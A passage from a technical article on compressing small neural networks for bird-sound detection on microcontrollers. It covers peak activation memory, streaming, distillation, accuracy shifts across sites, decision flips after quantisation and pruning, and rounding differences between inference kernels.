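Wang and Li found that removing filters, a form of structured pruning, saved time even when they removed only a few. But according to Daghero and colleagues, it reduces accuracy more than removing the same number of weights individually. *SparseRT* (2020) cites evidence that training a smaller network from scratch often gives better accuracy than structured pruning.

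Zabidi and colleagues based DrongoNet-Micro on the design of TinyChirp's network but cut the spectrogram from 80 frequency bands to 16. They also replaced the largest layer, which held 99% of the parameters, with a simple average of each channel. The averaging lowered AUC by 1.5 percentage points, and they made up the difference by training with a loss function that gives more weight to difficult clips. DrongoNet-Micro has 28 times fewer parameters than TinyChirp's network, and its AUC is within 0.1 points of what TinyChirp's network reaches after retraining on the same tropical recordings. None of its weights come from TinyChirp, so it is a new model with a related design.

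### What has to fit in working memory

The weights can stay in flash while a network runs, but the activations need SRAM. In the ordinary way of running a layer, the device holds the layer's whole input and whole output at the same time. The network's peak memory is the largest such total. For TinyChirp's spectrogram network in 8-bit form, the sizes that Huang and colleagues give for each layer lead to these totals:

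| Layer | Input (bytes) | Output (bytes) | Input + output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 14,720 | 56,784 | 71,504 | 40 |
| Pooling | 56,784 | 14,196 | 70,980 | 0 |
| Second convolution | 14,196 | 13,172 | 27,368 | 148 |
| Pooling | 13,172 | 3,168 | 16,340 | 0 |
| First dense layer | 3,168 | 8 | 3,176 | 25,352 |
| Second dense layer | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |

Pooling shrinks the grid by keeping the largest value in each small block. A dense layer connects every input to every output. Memory use peaks at 71,504 bytes in a layer with only 40 parameters, while the dense layer that holds almost all the parameters needs about 3 kB. Pruning 90% of the weights in that dense layer could make the file much smaller but would leave peak memory unchanged.

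Larger networks show the same pattern. *MCUNetV2* (2021) describes an image classifier in which one early block needs eight times as much memory as the rest of the network. *Edge AI and TinyML for Resource-Constrained Agriculture* (2026) reports that peak activation memory, more than file size, often determines whether a network can run on a microcontroller. Structured pruning helps because it shrinks the inputs to later layers, which is why *SpArSe* (2019) combines it with the removal of individual weights.

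In *Deep Microcompression*, Busoye and colleagues wanted to run LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits, on a chip with 2 kB of RAM. They first compressed its weights from 145 kB to 2.66 kB, and accuracy fell only from 99.42% to 98.77%, but the network didn't fit because its activations needed 5.74 kB. They then made a second version by pruning the early layers much harder. Its weights took up 16 kB, but its activations needed only 1.27 kB, and it ran on the chip with 98.17% accuracy.

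In DrongoNet-Micro, the input takes up 2,944 bytes and the first layer has six filters. If each filter's output is as large as the input, the layer needs 20,608 bytes to hold the input and all six outputs. Zabidi and colleagues measured 23.0 kB for the entire network's working area and recommend reserving at least 25.8 kB. The AudioMoth's microcontroller has 32 kB of memory, so reserving 25.8 kB leaves about 6 kB for the rest of the firmware's data.

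DrongoNet-Edge has 80 frequency bands and 16 filters in its first layer, and it needs 290 kB of memory. Its 33 kB file would fit easily in the AudioMoth's flash, but its activations would be too large even for the separate 256 kB memory chip. On the test clips, it missed 25 of 2,500 birds and raised 41 false alarms, while Micro missed 42 birds and raised 444 false alarms. AudioMoth users therefore have to accept about ten times as many false alarms to stay within the memory available for activations.

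### Running the same network in less memory

Several methods reduce peak memory without changing the network's design or weights. One writes a layer's output over the parts of its input that the layer no longer needs. *Right In-Place (RiP) Convolution* (Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe, 2026) gives a formula for how far apart the input and output must start in memory so that no input is overwritten before it is used. For the first layer of TinyChirp's network, the formula gives about 57,000 bytes instead of 71,504. On Raspberry Pi Pico boards, the method cut the peak memory of eleven image networks by 12.5% to 33.3%, and every output was bit-for-bit identical.

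They also found a mistake in an earlier formula for the same purpose. The formula's inventors had deployed a digit classifier, and in all three of its convolutional layers the formula reserved space for one or two numbers too few. New outputs therefore overwrote inputs that the layer still needed. Nothing crashed, because the overwritten values lay inside the memory reserved for the network.

Streaming saves far more memory for networks that read raw sound. TinyChirp's raw-sound convolutional network has fewer than 1,000 parameters, but the four filters in its first layer each produce 48,000 values, which take up 192,000 bytes in total in 8-bit form. Each value depends on only three neighbouring samples, so a streaming version buffers just the last three. When a new sample replaces the oldest, the layer computes one value per filter and passes it to the next layer, which has its own small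 buffer.

Further on, the network averages each channel over the whole clip. The device can do this with a running total as well:

y(k) = y(k − 1) + a(k)/N

Here a(k) is the kth value in the channel, N is the number of values, and y(N) is their average. The device never has to store the full channel. This form of streaming stops at any layer that needs the whole clip at once, such as a dense layer that combines values from different times.

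Huang and Baccelli (2025), in *Tiny Déjà Vu*, built a tool that converts networks in this way. On random inputs, the outputs of the original and converted networks differed by less than 0.00000001, and accuracy on real tasks was the same. On the corn bunting team's nRF52840 board, memory use fell from about 75 kB to 1 kB. An optional setting can halve the buffers by storing their values in a 16-bit floating-point format, but the converted network is then no longer practically equivalent to the tested one. This setting lowered the accuracy of TinyChirp's raw-sound convolutional network from 94.3% to 91.2%, and Huang and Baccelli recommend retraining before using it.

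Streaming can also take longer. On a 128 MHz chip, Duboisset and colleagues ran TinyChirp's spectrogram network in 113 milliseconds without streaming and 536 milliseconds with it. The largest of their own spectrogram networks fitted in memory only with streaming, and then took 4.9 seconds to process a three-second clip. To keep up with live sound, the device would need an accelerator or would have to skip some clips, in which case it would miss birds that the tested network would have found, even though it runs the same network.

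### Replacing layers that the tools can't convert

Engineers sometimes have to replace a layer because the conversion software or the chip doesn't support it. WrenNet, the network Ciapponi and colleagues built to distinguish 70 Alpine species, has a recurrent layer that reads the sound in short segments and updates a list of 64 numbers after each one. The layer can carry this list through the whole recording, so earlier sounds can affect how it processes later ones.

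Duboisset and colleagues wanted to include WrenNet in their comparison of 8-bit networks, but its recurrent layer didn't convert to the standard 8-bit format, so they removed it and kept a simpler component that takes a weighted average over time. They also gave the network TinyChirp's spectrogram, made from sound at 16,000 samples per second. The original WrenNet uses 32,000 samples per second and learns its own spacing of frequency bands. They trained their version on birds from around Paris.

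They still call the result WrenNet, noting in a footnote that the name refers to their altered version. It scored 0.97 for ten species on a measure that combines recall and precision. That score is little evidence of how well the original WrenNet performs, which was 70% accurate on its 70 species. The original's energy figures don't apply to the altered network either. Ciapponi and colleagues had run the original on an AudioMoth using custom firmware, so the obstacle was the conversion route, not a basic limit of microcontrollers.

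The same name may refer to different networks even when no one has deliberately changed the model. Huang and colleagues list 1,600 parameters for TinyChirp's transformer, a different type of network that also reads raw sound, but Duboisset and colleagues counted 2,306 when they rebuilt it from the published code. The code and the paper evidently describe different networks, so a user who knows only the name can't tell which one a device runs.

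### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. An ordinary label names only the right species, while the teacher's output also shows which other species sound similar by giving them higher probabilities than the rest.

Ciapponi and colleagues used BirdNET as the teacher for WrenNet. They ran each training clip through BirdNET, saved its scores, and trained the student to reduce

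L = 0.6 × L(labels) + 0.4 × L(teacher)

The first term measures the student's error against the species labels, and the second measures how far its output is from BirdNET's. Before comparing the two outputs, the researchers softened both with a setting called temperature, which gives less likely answers more weight. At their temperature of 3, probabilities of 90% and 10% for two species become about 68% and 32%.

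The student was nearly as accurate as its teacher, BirdNET, on eight distinctive species (89.9% versus 91.0%), but fell further behind on thirteen easily confused species (73.9% versus 82.9%). An average over both groups would understate the loss on the easily confused species, where ecologists most need help.

Distillation doesn't always help. When Zabidi and colleagues used DrongoNet-Edge to teach a network with Micro's design, the student reached an AUC of 0.976, lower than the 0.981 that Micro reached without a teacher. They suspect that the teacher's outputs depended on detail in its 80 frequency bands that the student's 16 bands did not capture.

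A network trained on labels from a larger model can also learn that model's mistakes, even without distillation in the strict sense. TinyChirp and PolyChirp both used BirdNET to find the bird songs in their recordings, and accepted a clip as a target species only if BirdNET was at least 92% confident. If BirdNET mistakes one species for another, the small network learns the same mistake.

The test can't reveal the mistake, because BirdNET labelled the test clips too. If BirdNET misses a faint corn bunting and the clip enters TinyChirp's test set as "not corn bunting", a small network that correctly detects the bird is marked wrong. Duboisset and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure agreement with BirdNET, not with the truth. They add that the high confidence requirement favours loud, clear calls over the faint and overlapping ones common in real recordings.

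How much this matters depends on how well the teacher model performs where the sensor is deployed. Zabidi and colleagues cite a global evaluation in which BirdNET detected only 25.7% of the bird vocalisations at Asian sites. A detector trained on BirdNET's labels there could score well on its own test and still miss most vocalisations.

### What small models lose away from home

A smaller network may match a larger one on recordings like those it was trained on and do much worse on others. Zabidi and colleagues tested this by retraining their three designs and bulbul, an older bird detector with 373,169 parameters, on two public collections of ten-second clips. They then tested each network on unseen clips from those collections and on a third collection, BirdVox-DCASE-20k, which was not used in training.

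| Network | Parameters | AUC on familiar collections | AUC on the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| bulbul | 373,169 | 0.942 | 0.732 |
| DrongoNet-Edge | 25,890 | 0.938 | 0.670 |
| DrongoNet-Micro | 919 | 0.847 | 0.519 |
| DrongoNet-Nano | 763 | 0.821 | 0.468 |

Edge has 14 times fewer parameters than bulbul and was almost as good on the familiar collections, but the gap between them grew from 0.004 on those collections to 0.062 on the new one. Comparing the two only on the familiar collections would have hidden most of Edge's loss in performance. Micro did barely better than guessing on the new collection.

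Zabidi and colleagues blame the small networks' lack of capacity. That is plausible, but Micro and Nano also receive only 16 frequency bands, compared with Edge's 80, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capacity. Randomly altering the training clips, a common way to prepare a network for new conditions, did not solve the problem. The strongest alterations raised Nano's AUC to 0.547 but lowered Micro's to 0.465 and Edge's to 0.579.

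A small model trained on local recordings can outperform a much larger one that wasn't. BirdNET reached an AUC of 0.940 on the Southeast Asian test clips without any retraining, while DrongoNet-Micro, which is about 8,300 times smaller but had trained on recordings from the region, reached 0.981. A tiny network can therefore be the better choice at its home site, as long as nobody relies on its original score to justify moving it to a new region.

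### A compressed version or a new model

Whether a published score still applies after one of these changes depends mainly on whether anyone has retrained the network.

| Change | Relation to the tested network | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing memory within a layer | Identical outputs | Outputs on stored clips |
| Streaming at full precision | Outputs equal except for tiny rounding differences | Outputs on stored clips, and speed |
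| Converting to 8 bits | Same layers, with rounded values | Threshold and individual decisions |
| Skipping multiplications while running | Same weights, but different arithmetic | Accuracy of the complete firmware |
| Pruning and retraining | Starts from the tested weights, then changes them | Full evaluation |
| Replacing a layer, distilling, or training a smaller network | New weights | Full evaluation |

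When a network is made smaller without retraining, each remaining weight is derived from a weight in the tested network by a known rule. An engineer can run the same clip through both versions, compare them layer by layer, and treat any difference as an error to explain. Retraining breaks this connection because it adjusts the weights to give correct answers on the training clips, usually without rewarding agreement with the earlier version. The new network may reach the same score while making mistakes on different clips. Distillation does reward agreement, but only with the teacher network and only on the training clips.

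This distinction is about what evidence each change requires, not how much damage it does. A lightly pruned and retrained network may be much closer to the original than a badly quantised one, such as the MobileNets that fell to 0.1% accuracy. If someone pruned a tenth of DrongoNet-Micro's weights and retrained it, its recall might still be 98.3%, but they would have to measure it on labelled recordings before relying on that figure.

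## What average accuracy hides after compression

An engineer who has compressed a network usually runs both versions on the same test clips and compares their accuracy, the share of clips each one classifies correctly. Out of N clips, suppose that L are losses, which the original got right and the compressed version gets wrong, and G are gains, which went from wrong to right. Accuracy then changes by

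(G − L) / N

If gains and losses are equal, accuracy stays the same, however many of each there are. The flip rate, the share of clips on which the two versions disagree, adds them up instead:

(G + L + W) / N

W is the number of clips for which the two versions give different wrong answers, such as calling a wren a robin before compression and a dunnock after it. A detector with only two possible answers has no such clips, so its W is 0.

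High accuracy limits the flip rate only loosely. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that the flip rate between two versions can't exceed the sum of their error rates, because they can disagree on a clip only if at least one of them is wrong. DrongoNet-Micro makes 486 errors on its 5,000 test clips. Another version with 486 errors could disagree with it on anywhere from 0 to 972 clips.

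### A rare species in 5,000 clips

Take a classifier that is right on 90% of 5,000 test clips, 100 of which contain a rare species.

| | Clips | Right before compression | Right after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare species | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Everything else | 4,900 | 4,410 | 4,440 |
| Total | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,500 |

Recall on the rare species falls from 90% to 60%. That is a loss of 30 correct clips, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, and it is offset by 30 newly correct clips among the other 4,900. Accuracy is still exactly 90%, although at least 60 clips have changed between correct and incorrect. If a team installed the compressed version between two field seasons, detections of the rare species would fall by a third even if the population had not changed.

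Averaging over species instead of clips makes such a loss easier to notice because every species counts equally. Duboisset and colleagues average PolyChirp's scores over its ten species. With ten species, a 30-point fall in one species' recall lowers the average by 3 points, five times the effect on accuracy in the example. But a gain of 3.3 points in each of the other nine would still hide the loss.

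### Why decisions flip and why the flips cancel

A clip's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. Its decision flips when compression moves the score across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, a clip that scores 0.90 flips only if its score falls by more than 0.55, while a clip that scores 0.36 flips if its score falls by more than 0.01.

Zabidi and colleagues list DrongoNet-Micro's recall at several thresholds, along with its specificity, the share of clips without birds that it correctly rejects. The differences between neighbouring thresholds show how many test clips have scores in between:

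| Score | Clips with birds | Clips without birds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.35 | about 23 | about 190 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | about 30 | about 120 |

About 360 of the 5,000 clips, or 7%, are therefore within 0.05 of the threshold. If conversion moved no score by more than 0.05, only these clips could change class.

The actual number of flips would be much smaller, because a score also has to move toward the threshold and far enough to cross it. About 36 clips score within 0.01 below the threshold, and about 36 score within 0.01 above it. If conversion moved every score by 0.01, up or down at random, about half the clips in each group would cross the threshold. That makes about 36 flips, or 0.7% of the test set.

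Random changes of this kind also tend to leave accuracy almost unchanged. A bird clip just above the threshold becomes a loss if its score drops below it, and one just below becomes a gain if its score rises above it. Similar numbers of clips lie on each side, so gains and losses roughly cancel. The same is true of clips without birds, with the directions reversed. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the decisions have stayed the same.

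The errors are partly systematic, however. Rounding changes a weight by the same amount for every clip, and calls of one species resemble each other, so their scores may shift together. If those calls already score close to the threshold, the classifier can start missing many of them at once, and newly correct results on unrelated sounds can offset the loss in average accuracy.

Flips can also matter more in a sequence than in a test of separate images. *Compress and Compare* (Boggust, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from an interview study in which a quantised object detector produced jittery output, which its developers noticed only when they ran it on a device for a demonstration. An insect camera that takes several pictures a second could have a similar problem if a resting insect scored close to the threshold, because tiny differences between pictures would make the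 detection appear and disappear.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) first showed this pattern in pruned image classifiers, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks at each level of compression so that chance differences between networks would largely average out. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

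| Version | Accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | | |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

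Pruning half the weights reduced overall accuracy by less than one percentage point but significantly changed the relative accuracy of 170 classes. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more on average than the others gained, so a few classes accounted for most of the loss.

The smaller numbers in the table are less convincing. The researchers counted a class as changed if the difference had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would count as changed even if compression had no effect. The count for 16-bit floating point was 58, barely above that baseline, while the count for 8-bit integers was 119, more than double it. Rounding to 16 bits changes a network very little, yet the most common answer still changed for 2,019 images. Most of the 2,093 images that changed with 8-bit integers may therefore reflect differences between separately trained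 groups of networks. The study is strong evidence that heavy pruning harms some classes more than others, but weaker evidence that 8-bit conversion does.

The affected images were already difficult for uncompressed networks, which correctly classified only 39.8% of a sample of them, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues also had 85 people describe 1,230 images. Of the affected images, 43.6% required telling apart similar categories, such as a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 8.9% of the others, so some of the apparent losses were probably not real mistakes. In bird monitoring, the closest equivalents are faint or overlapping songs and species with similar calls.

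### Evidence from language models

Most recent studies of flips use language models, which are easy to test on thousands of multiple-choice questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the word "flips" for compressed models, compared six ways of quantising language models on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the multiple-choice figures by a further 20% to 40%.

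On multiple-choice questions, compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. This is surprising because a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer has only one right one to change to. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, here the difference in probability between the model's two most probable answers. For the largest Llama 2 model on one set of questions, the average margin was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantising it to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones, and enough of the changed wrong answers became right to make up for most of the losses.

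Small language models can change their answers often even when compressed to 8 bits. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 8,398 questions. The 8-bit version answered 5.0% of them differently from the original, although its accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 49.6% for the original. A 6-bit version had an accuracy of 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit version on 15.8% of the questions.

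Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that the best measure of change in a model's probabilities for predicting the flip rate was total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each possible answer. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the flip rate was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and in 95% of cases it was between 0.89 and 1.29 times.

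For a detector with two possible answers, total variation is the absolute difference between the two versions' scores. If the same ratio held for birds, an average score difference of 0.01 would flip about 1% of clips, close to the 0.7% calculated above from DrongoNet-Micro's scores. The comparison is rough because the calculation assumes that scores near the threshold change as much as the rest, and because a language model picks its most probable answer, while DrongoNet-Micro applies a threshold of 0.35.

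Many compression reports instead give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For small changes in the probabilities, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the number of flips grows in proportion to the change, so averaging the divergence over many predictions gives too much weight to a few large changes. Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies across different models and texts. In 11% of pairs, the copy with the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence had changed more decisions, compared with 1% for total variation.

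A flip rate doesn't show whether the new decisions are better or worse. Felicio pruned one model by two methods that produced nearly the same flip rate. One method lowered accuracy on mathematical problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Evaluators therefore need labelled clips to tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) is closer to the case of a bird classifier. Khan and Tiwari compress a model that reads a text and a question and assigns a probability to each of several listed answers, without generating text. They tested it on 1,221 items like those it was trained on and 800 questions of an unfamiliar kind.

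| Version | Familiar items flipped | Unfamiliar questions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 4-bit weights | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Last six layers removed | 0.9% | 9.1% |

The model's margins were much smaller on the unfamiliar questions. Its first choice was less than 2.7 times as probable as its second on 59% of them, compared with 4% of the familiar questions. The 4-bit version changed 171 of the 800 answers to unfamiliar questions. Of these, 52 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only half a point.

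A bird recorder may have the same problem when it moves to a new site. Unfamiliar background noise and distant calls would probably leave more clips close to the threshold, so the same rounding errors would flip more of them. A flip rate measured on the original test clips would therefore be too low for the new site. Measuring the rate on recordings from the new site is relatively easy, because counting disagreements between two versions of the model requires no labels.

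Khan and Tiwari also found that removing the model's last seven layers changed the top answer on only about 1% of items, but lowered the average probability of that answer from 92% to 35%. Software that takes the most probable answer would behave almost as before, but a sensor that saves a clip only when the score passes a fixed threshold could discard most of what it used to save. The flip rate for a sensor therefore has to count changes in the decision after the threshold, not changes in the most probable class.

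### How far this applies to bird and insect classifiers

The arithmetic of gains and losses and the explanation by margins apply to any classifier, but the flip rates do not carry over to a tiny bird detector. The model in *Sirius-Tiamat* has about 460,000 times as many parameters as DrongoNet-Micro. Dutta and colleagues found that larger models usually flip less and that easier questions cause fewer flips. By these trends, a tiny bird detector should flip more because the network is very small, but less because its task is fairly easy.

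Microcontrollers also round more values than many of these studies did. Khan and T rounded only the weights, as did Khan and Tiwari in their main tests, but an all-integer bird detector also rounds its activations. When Khan and Tiwari rounded both to 8 bits, about 30% of decisions changed, almost all because of one type of layer. Leaving that type in floating point reduced this to 2.9%. Dutta and colleagues tested a method that uses 8 bits for both weights and activations. On one set of questions, it changed 3.1% of one model's right answers and 36.4% of another's. DrongoNet's nearly constant AUC rules out damage on that scale, but a small number of its decisions could still have changed.

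There appear to be no published comparisons of each species' recall before and after compression for ecological models. Zabidi and colleagues report the effect of quantising DrongoNet as a change in AUC, with all birds pooled into one class. Their collection covers 1,677 species, and the test set has 2,500 bird clips, or about 1.5 per species on average. If conversion reduced the detector to guessing for one species with that many clips, the overall AUC would fall by only about 0.0003. The test set can show whether the network detects birds in general, but it is too small to show which species the network stops detecting after conversion.

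*An empirical investigation into audio pipeline approaches for classifying bird species* (2021) comes closer. It includes a confusion matrix for a bird classifier after pruning and 8-bit quantisation, which shows how often the classifier mistakes each class for each other class. It reports that accuracy rose by 13% and that the compressed model did not confuse any classes. That improvement is also a large change in behaviour. If it means 13 percentage points, the compressed model classifies at least 13% of the test clips differently from the original.

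Compression may reduce accuracy most for rare species. *A Bird Song Detector for improving bird identification through Deep Learning* (2025) describes an uncompressed classifier for the Doñana wetlands in Spain whose recall for each species closely followed the number of examples. It never recognised the common kestrel, with two examples, or the black kite, with nine. A classifier is likely to have small margins on species it barely recognises, so these could plausibly be the first it stops recognising after compression, but nobody seems to have tested this on a field sensor.

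### A shift in scores that leaves AUC unchanged

Compression can also move all scores in the same direction. AUC can't reveal such a shift, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a bird clip scores s⁺, a clip without a bird scores s⁻, and conversion adds a constant c to both, then

s⁺ + c > s⁻ + c

is true exactly when s⁺ > s⁻. Every pair keeps its order, so AUC stays the same. The same holds for any change that preserves the order of the scores, such as halving them all. A threshold is a fixed number, however, so the decisions change.

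For DrongoNet-Micro, lowering every score by 0.05 would be equivalent to raising the threshold from 0.35 to 0.40, which also changes how many clips the recorder saves. A recorder that listens all day processes 28,800 three-second clips. If 10% of them contain birds, the share it saves is

0.1 × recall + 0.9 × (1 − specificity)

At the intended threshold of 0.35, this gives 0.1 × 0.983 + 0.9 × 0.177 = 0.258, or 25.8%.

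| | Scores 0.05 higher | No shift | Scores 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent threshold | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| AUC | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Accuracy on the test clips | 87.0% | 90.3% | 92.1% |
| Recall | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Clips saved | 32.7% | 25.8% | 21.3% |
| Days to fill a 32 GB card | 35 | 45 | 54 |

With the lower scores, the recorder would save about 1,280 fewer clips a day. Most of the lost clips would be false alarms, but about 35 would contain birds, raising the number of missed bird clips from about 49 to 84 a day. AUC would not reflect any of this, and accuracy would rise by 1.8 points. An engineer who checked only those two figures would conclude that conversion had improved the detector, although its recall had fallen below the 98% that Zabidi and colleagues required.

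With a shift in the other direction, the recorder would find more birds but fill its card ten days sooner. If the team had planned its visits around the 45-day estimate, the recorder would stop saving clips before the next one and miss every bird until then.

Once someone notices a uniform shift in scores, they can easily correct it by moving the threshold by the same amount, which is why Duboisset and colleagues recommend retuning thresholds after conversion. Random changes in individual scores are harder to correct because no single threshold restores all the original decisions.

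### Flips caused by retraining

Flips also occur without compression, when the same network is trained twice. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in a random order, so two runs produce different networks. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a small image classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. Its accuracy stayed at about 91.7%, but any two of the networks disagreed on 8.0% of test images on average. Even with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, networks trained on graphics processors disagreed on 3.7%, because the hardware does not always perform its calculations in the same way. On ordinary processors, identical settings gave identical networks.

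Disagreement can be higher on other kinds of data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports rates of 10.3% to 11.9% for ordinary training on one of its datasets, depending on which examples were in the test set.

A good 8-bit conversion changes little compared with these figures. It flipped 0.5% of familiar items and 3.4% of unfamiliar ones in *Sirius-Tiamat*, and 5.0% of answers in the small language model that Khan and T tested. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the objection is right that retraining often changes more decisions than careful quantisation.

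The flips from conversion can still matter, because an evaluation describes the particular networks tested and a sensor runs only one. The 98.3% recall of DrongoNet-Micro is an average over five training runs, each of which missed between 34 and 53 of the 2,500 bird clips. If a team deploys the network that missed 34 and later replaces it with the one that missed 53, the sensor's detections may change even though the birds have not. Replacing a network with its converted version raises the same problem. A downward shift of 0.05 would add about 30 missed clips, more than the 19-clip difference between the best and worst runs.

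Compression can also have effects that persist across training runs, which is why Hooker and colleagues compared groups of 30 networks. If pruned networks consistently do worse on the same classes, training another one won't fix this, and neither will averaging results from many recorders that run the same file.

Disagreement between training runs is a useful baseline for judging how much conversion has changed a network. A converted file that disagrees with its original on 0.5% of clips is much closer to it than a retrained network is likely to be. If they disagree on 8%, the converted file is about as different from the tested network as a retrained one would be, and its developers should evaluate it as a new model.

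### What an evaluator should report

To show that a converted network still behaves like the tested one, an evaluator should run both on the same clips, each with the front-end and threshold it will use in the field. The evaluator should report how many clips went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, because 30 changes each way leave accuracy the same even though 60 decisions differ. The converted network should run on the sensor itself, since the same model file can give different decisions on different devices.

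The evaluation report needs to list recall for each species, along with the number of test clips used to calculate it. For the rare species in the example, "90 of 100 before compression, 60 of 100 after" would reveal the drop in recall. If a detector reports only "bird" or "no bird", the evaluator can still group the test clips by species and count how many of each the detector finds.

The differences between the two versions' scores help explain the flips. Their signed average measures an overall shift, and the average of their absolute values measures how far scores move in either direction. If both averages are 0.05 in size, all the scores have moved in the same direction and a new threshold may be enough. If the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 0.05, the scores have scattered and changing the threshold won't restore the original decisions.

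Unlabelled recordings from the deployment site can be used to measure the flip rate and score differences, and may also help correct a shift. Khan and Tiwari rescaled the probabilities of the model that had lost six layers to match those of the original, without using labels. This reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 39.2% to 3.6%. For a bird recorder, the equivalent would be to set the threshold so that the converted network saves the same share of local recordings as the original, and then check for remaining flips.

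The number of clips tested limits how small a flip rate the test can rule out. If two versions agree on all of n randomly chosen clips, the true flip rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 5,000 clips, that is below 0.06% for recordings of that kind. But if only 30 of those clips contain the rare species, the flip rate on that species could still be nearly 10%.

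## Why the same model file can give different outputs on different devices

Even if a hash confirms that two recorders have the same 8-bit model file, their scores may differ when the same clip is played to both. Their kernels may round results differently, and their microphones and front-ends may pass different numbers to the first layer.

### Exact sums and inexact rounding

A processor rounds after every floating-point operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the result rounds back to 16,777,216, and adding another 1 has no effect either. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 16,777,218. Kernels for different chips add numbers in different orders, because some chips add four at a time and others eight or sixteen. The same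 floating-point network can therefore give slightly different outputs on different chips.

Adding integers in any order gives the same total, as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) calculated that a 32-bit total can hold the sum of at least 131,072 products of 8-bit numbers, which is more than 40 times as many as the longest sum in TinyChirp's spectrogram network contains.

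Many desktop processors, where developers usually test their models, are an exception. An older instruction for x86 chips, the family made by Intel and AMD, multiplies two pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products in only 16 bits. If the sum exceeds 32,767, the chip clips it to 32,767. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra give the example of 200 × 90 + 210 × 90, which should be 36,900 but becomes 32,767. Kernels that pair the numbers differently clip different sums, so the order matters again. Newer Intel chips can add directly in 32 bits, and the Arm instructions the two researchers examined do not clip.

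After computing the sum, a kernel requantises it by multiplying by the factor M and rounding to 8 bits. Kernels can differ more in how they do this than in how they compute the sum. The worked layer in the quantisation section had an output range of 0 to 2.55. If calibration had given a range of 0 to 2.72 instead, M would be 0.009375, which a kernel can store as 0.6/2⁶. Suppose a clip produces a sum of 3,893. One kernel rounds after multiplying by 0.6 and again after dividing by 2⁶, while another rounds only at the end.

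| Step | Rounding twice | Rounding once |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 3,893 by 0.6 | 2,335.8, rounded to 2,336 | 2,335.8 |
| Divide by 2⁶ | 36.5 | 36.497 |
| Round to an integer | 37 | 36 |
| Add the zero-point, −128 | −91 | −92 |

Rounding once is more accurate here, but a kernel that rounds once is the wrong one to install if the tested model rounded twice. The two rules disagree on about one total in 128 with this value of M. TinyChirp's first layer has 56,784 outputs, so if its totals were spread evenly and it used a similar M, about 440 would differ by one step before ReLU set negative outputs to zero. The next layer would then add up these slightly different inputs.

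Kernels can also round exact halves differently. In *Rounding differences between TF and gemmlowp*, a discussion about one of Google's matrix libraries, developers noted that TensorFlow rounded halves upwards, while gemmlowp rounded negative halves downwards. A value of −36.5 therefore became −36 in TensorFlow and −37 in gemmlowp.

These differences often come from deliberate changes. In *Simplify quantized multiplier*, Pinitas (2021) removed the second rounding from another Google library, ruy, because it seemed unnecessary and complicated the code. According to a comment in Google's *apply multiplier* source code, the simplified version is not meant to define the correct answer bit for bit.

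A single program can use both rounding rules. The developer post *Mixed rounding behavior in quantized model using TFL Interpreter* reports tests of seven operations with TensorFlow Lite's reference kernels, the simple, slow routines that programmers use to check faster ones. Ordinary convolutions, dense layers and averages rounded once, while additions, subtractions, multiplications and depthwise convolutions rounded twice.

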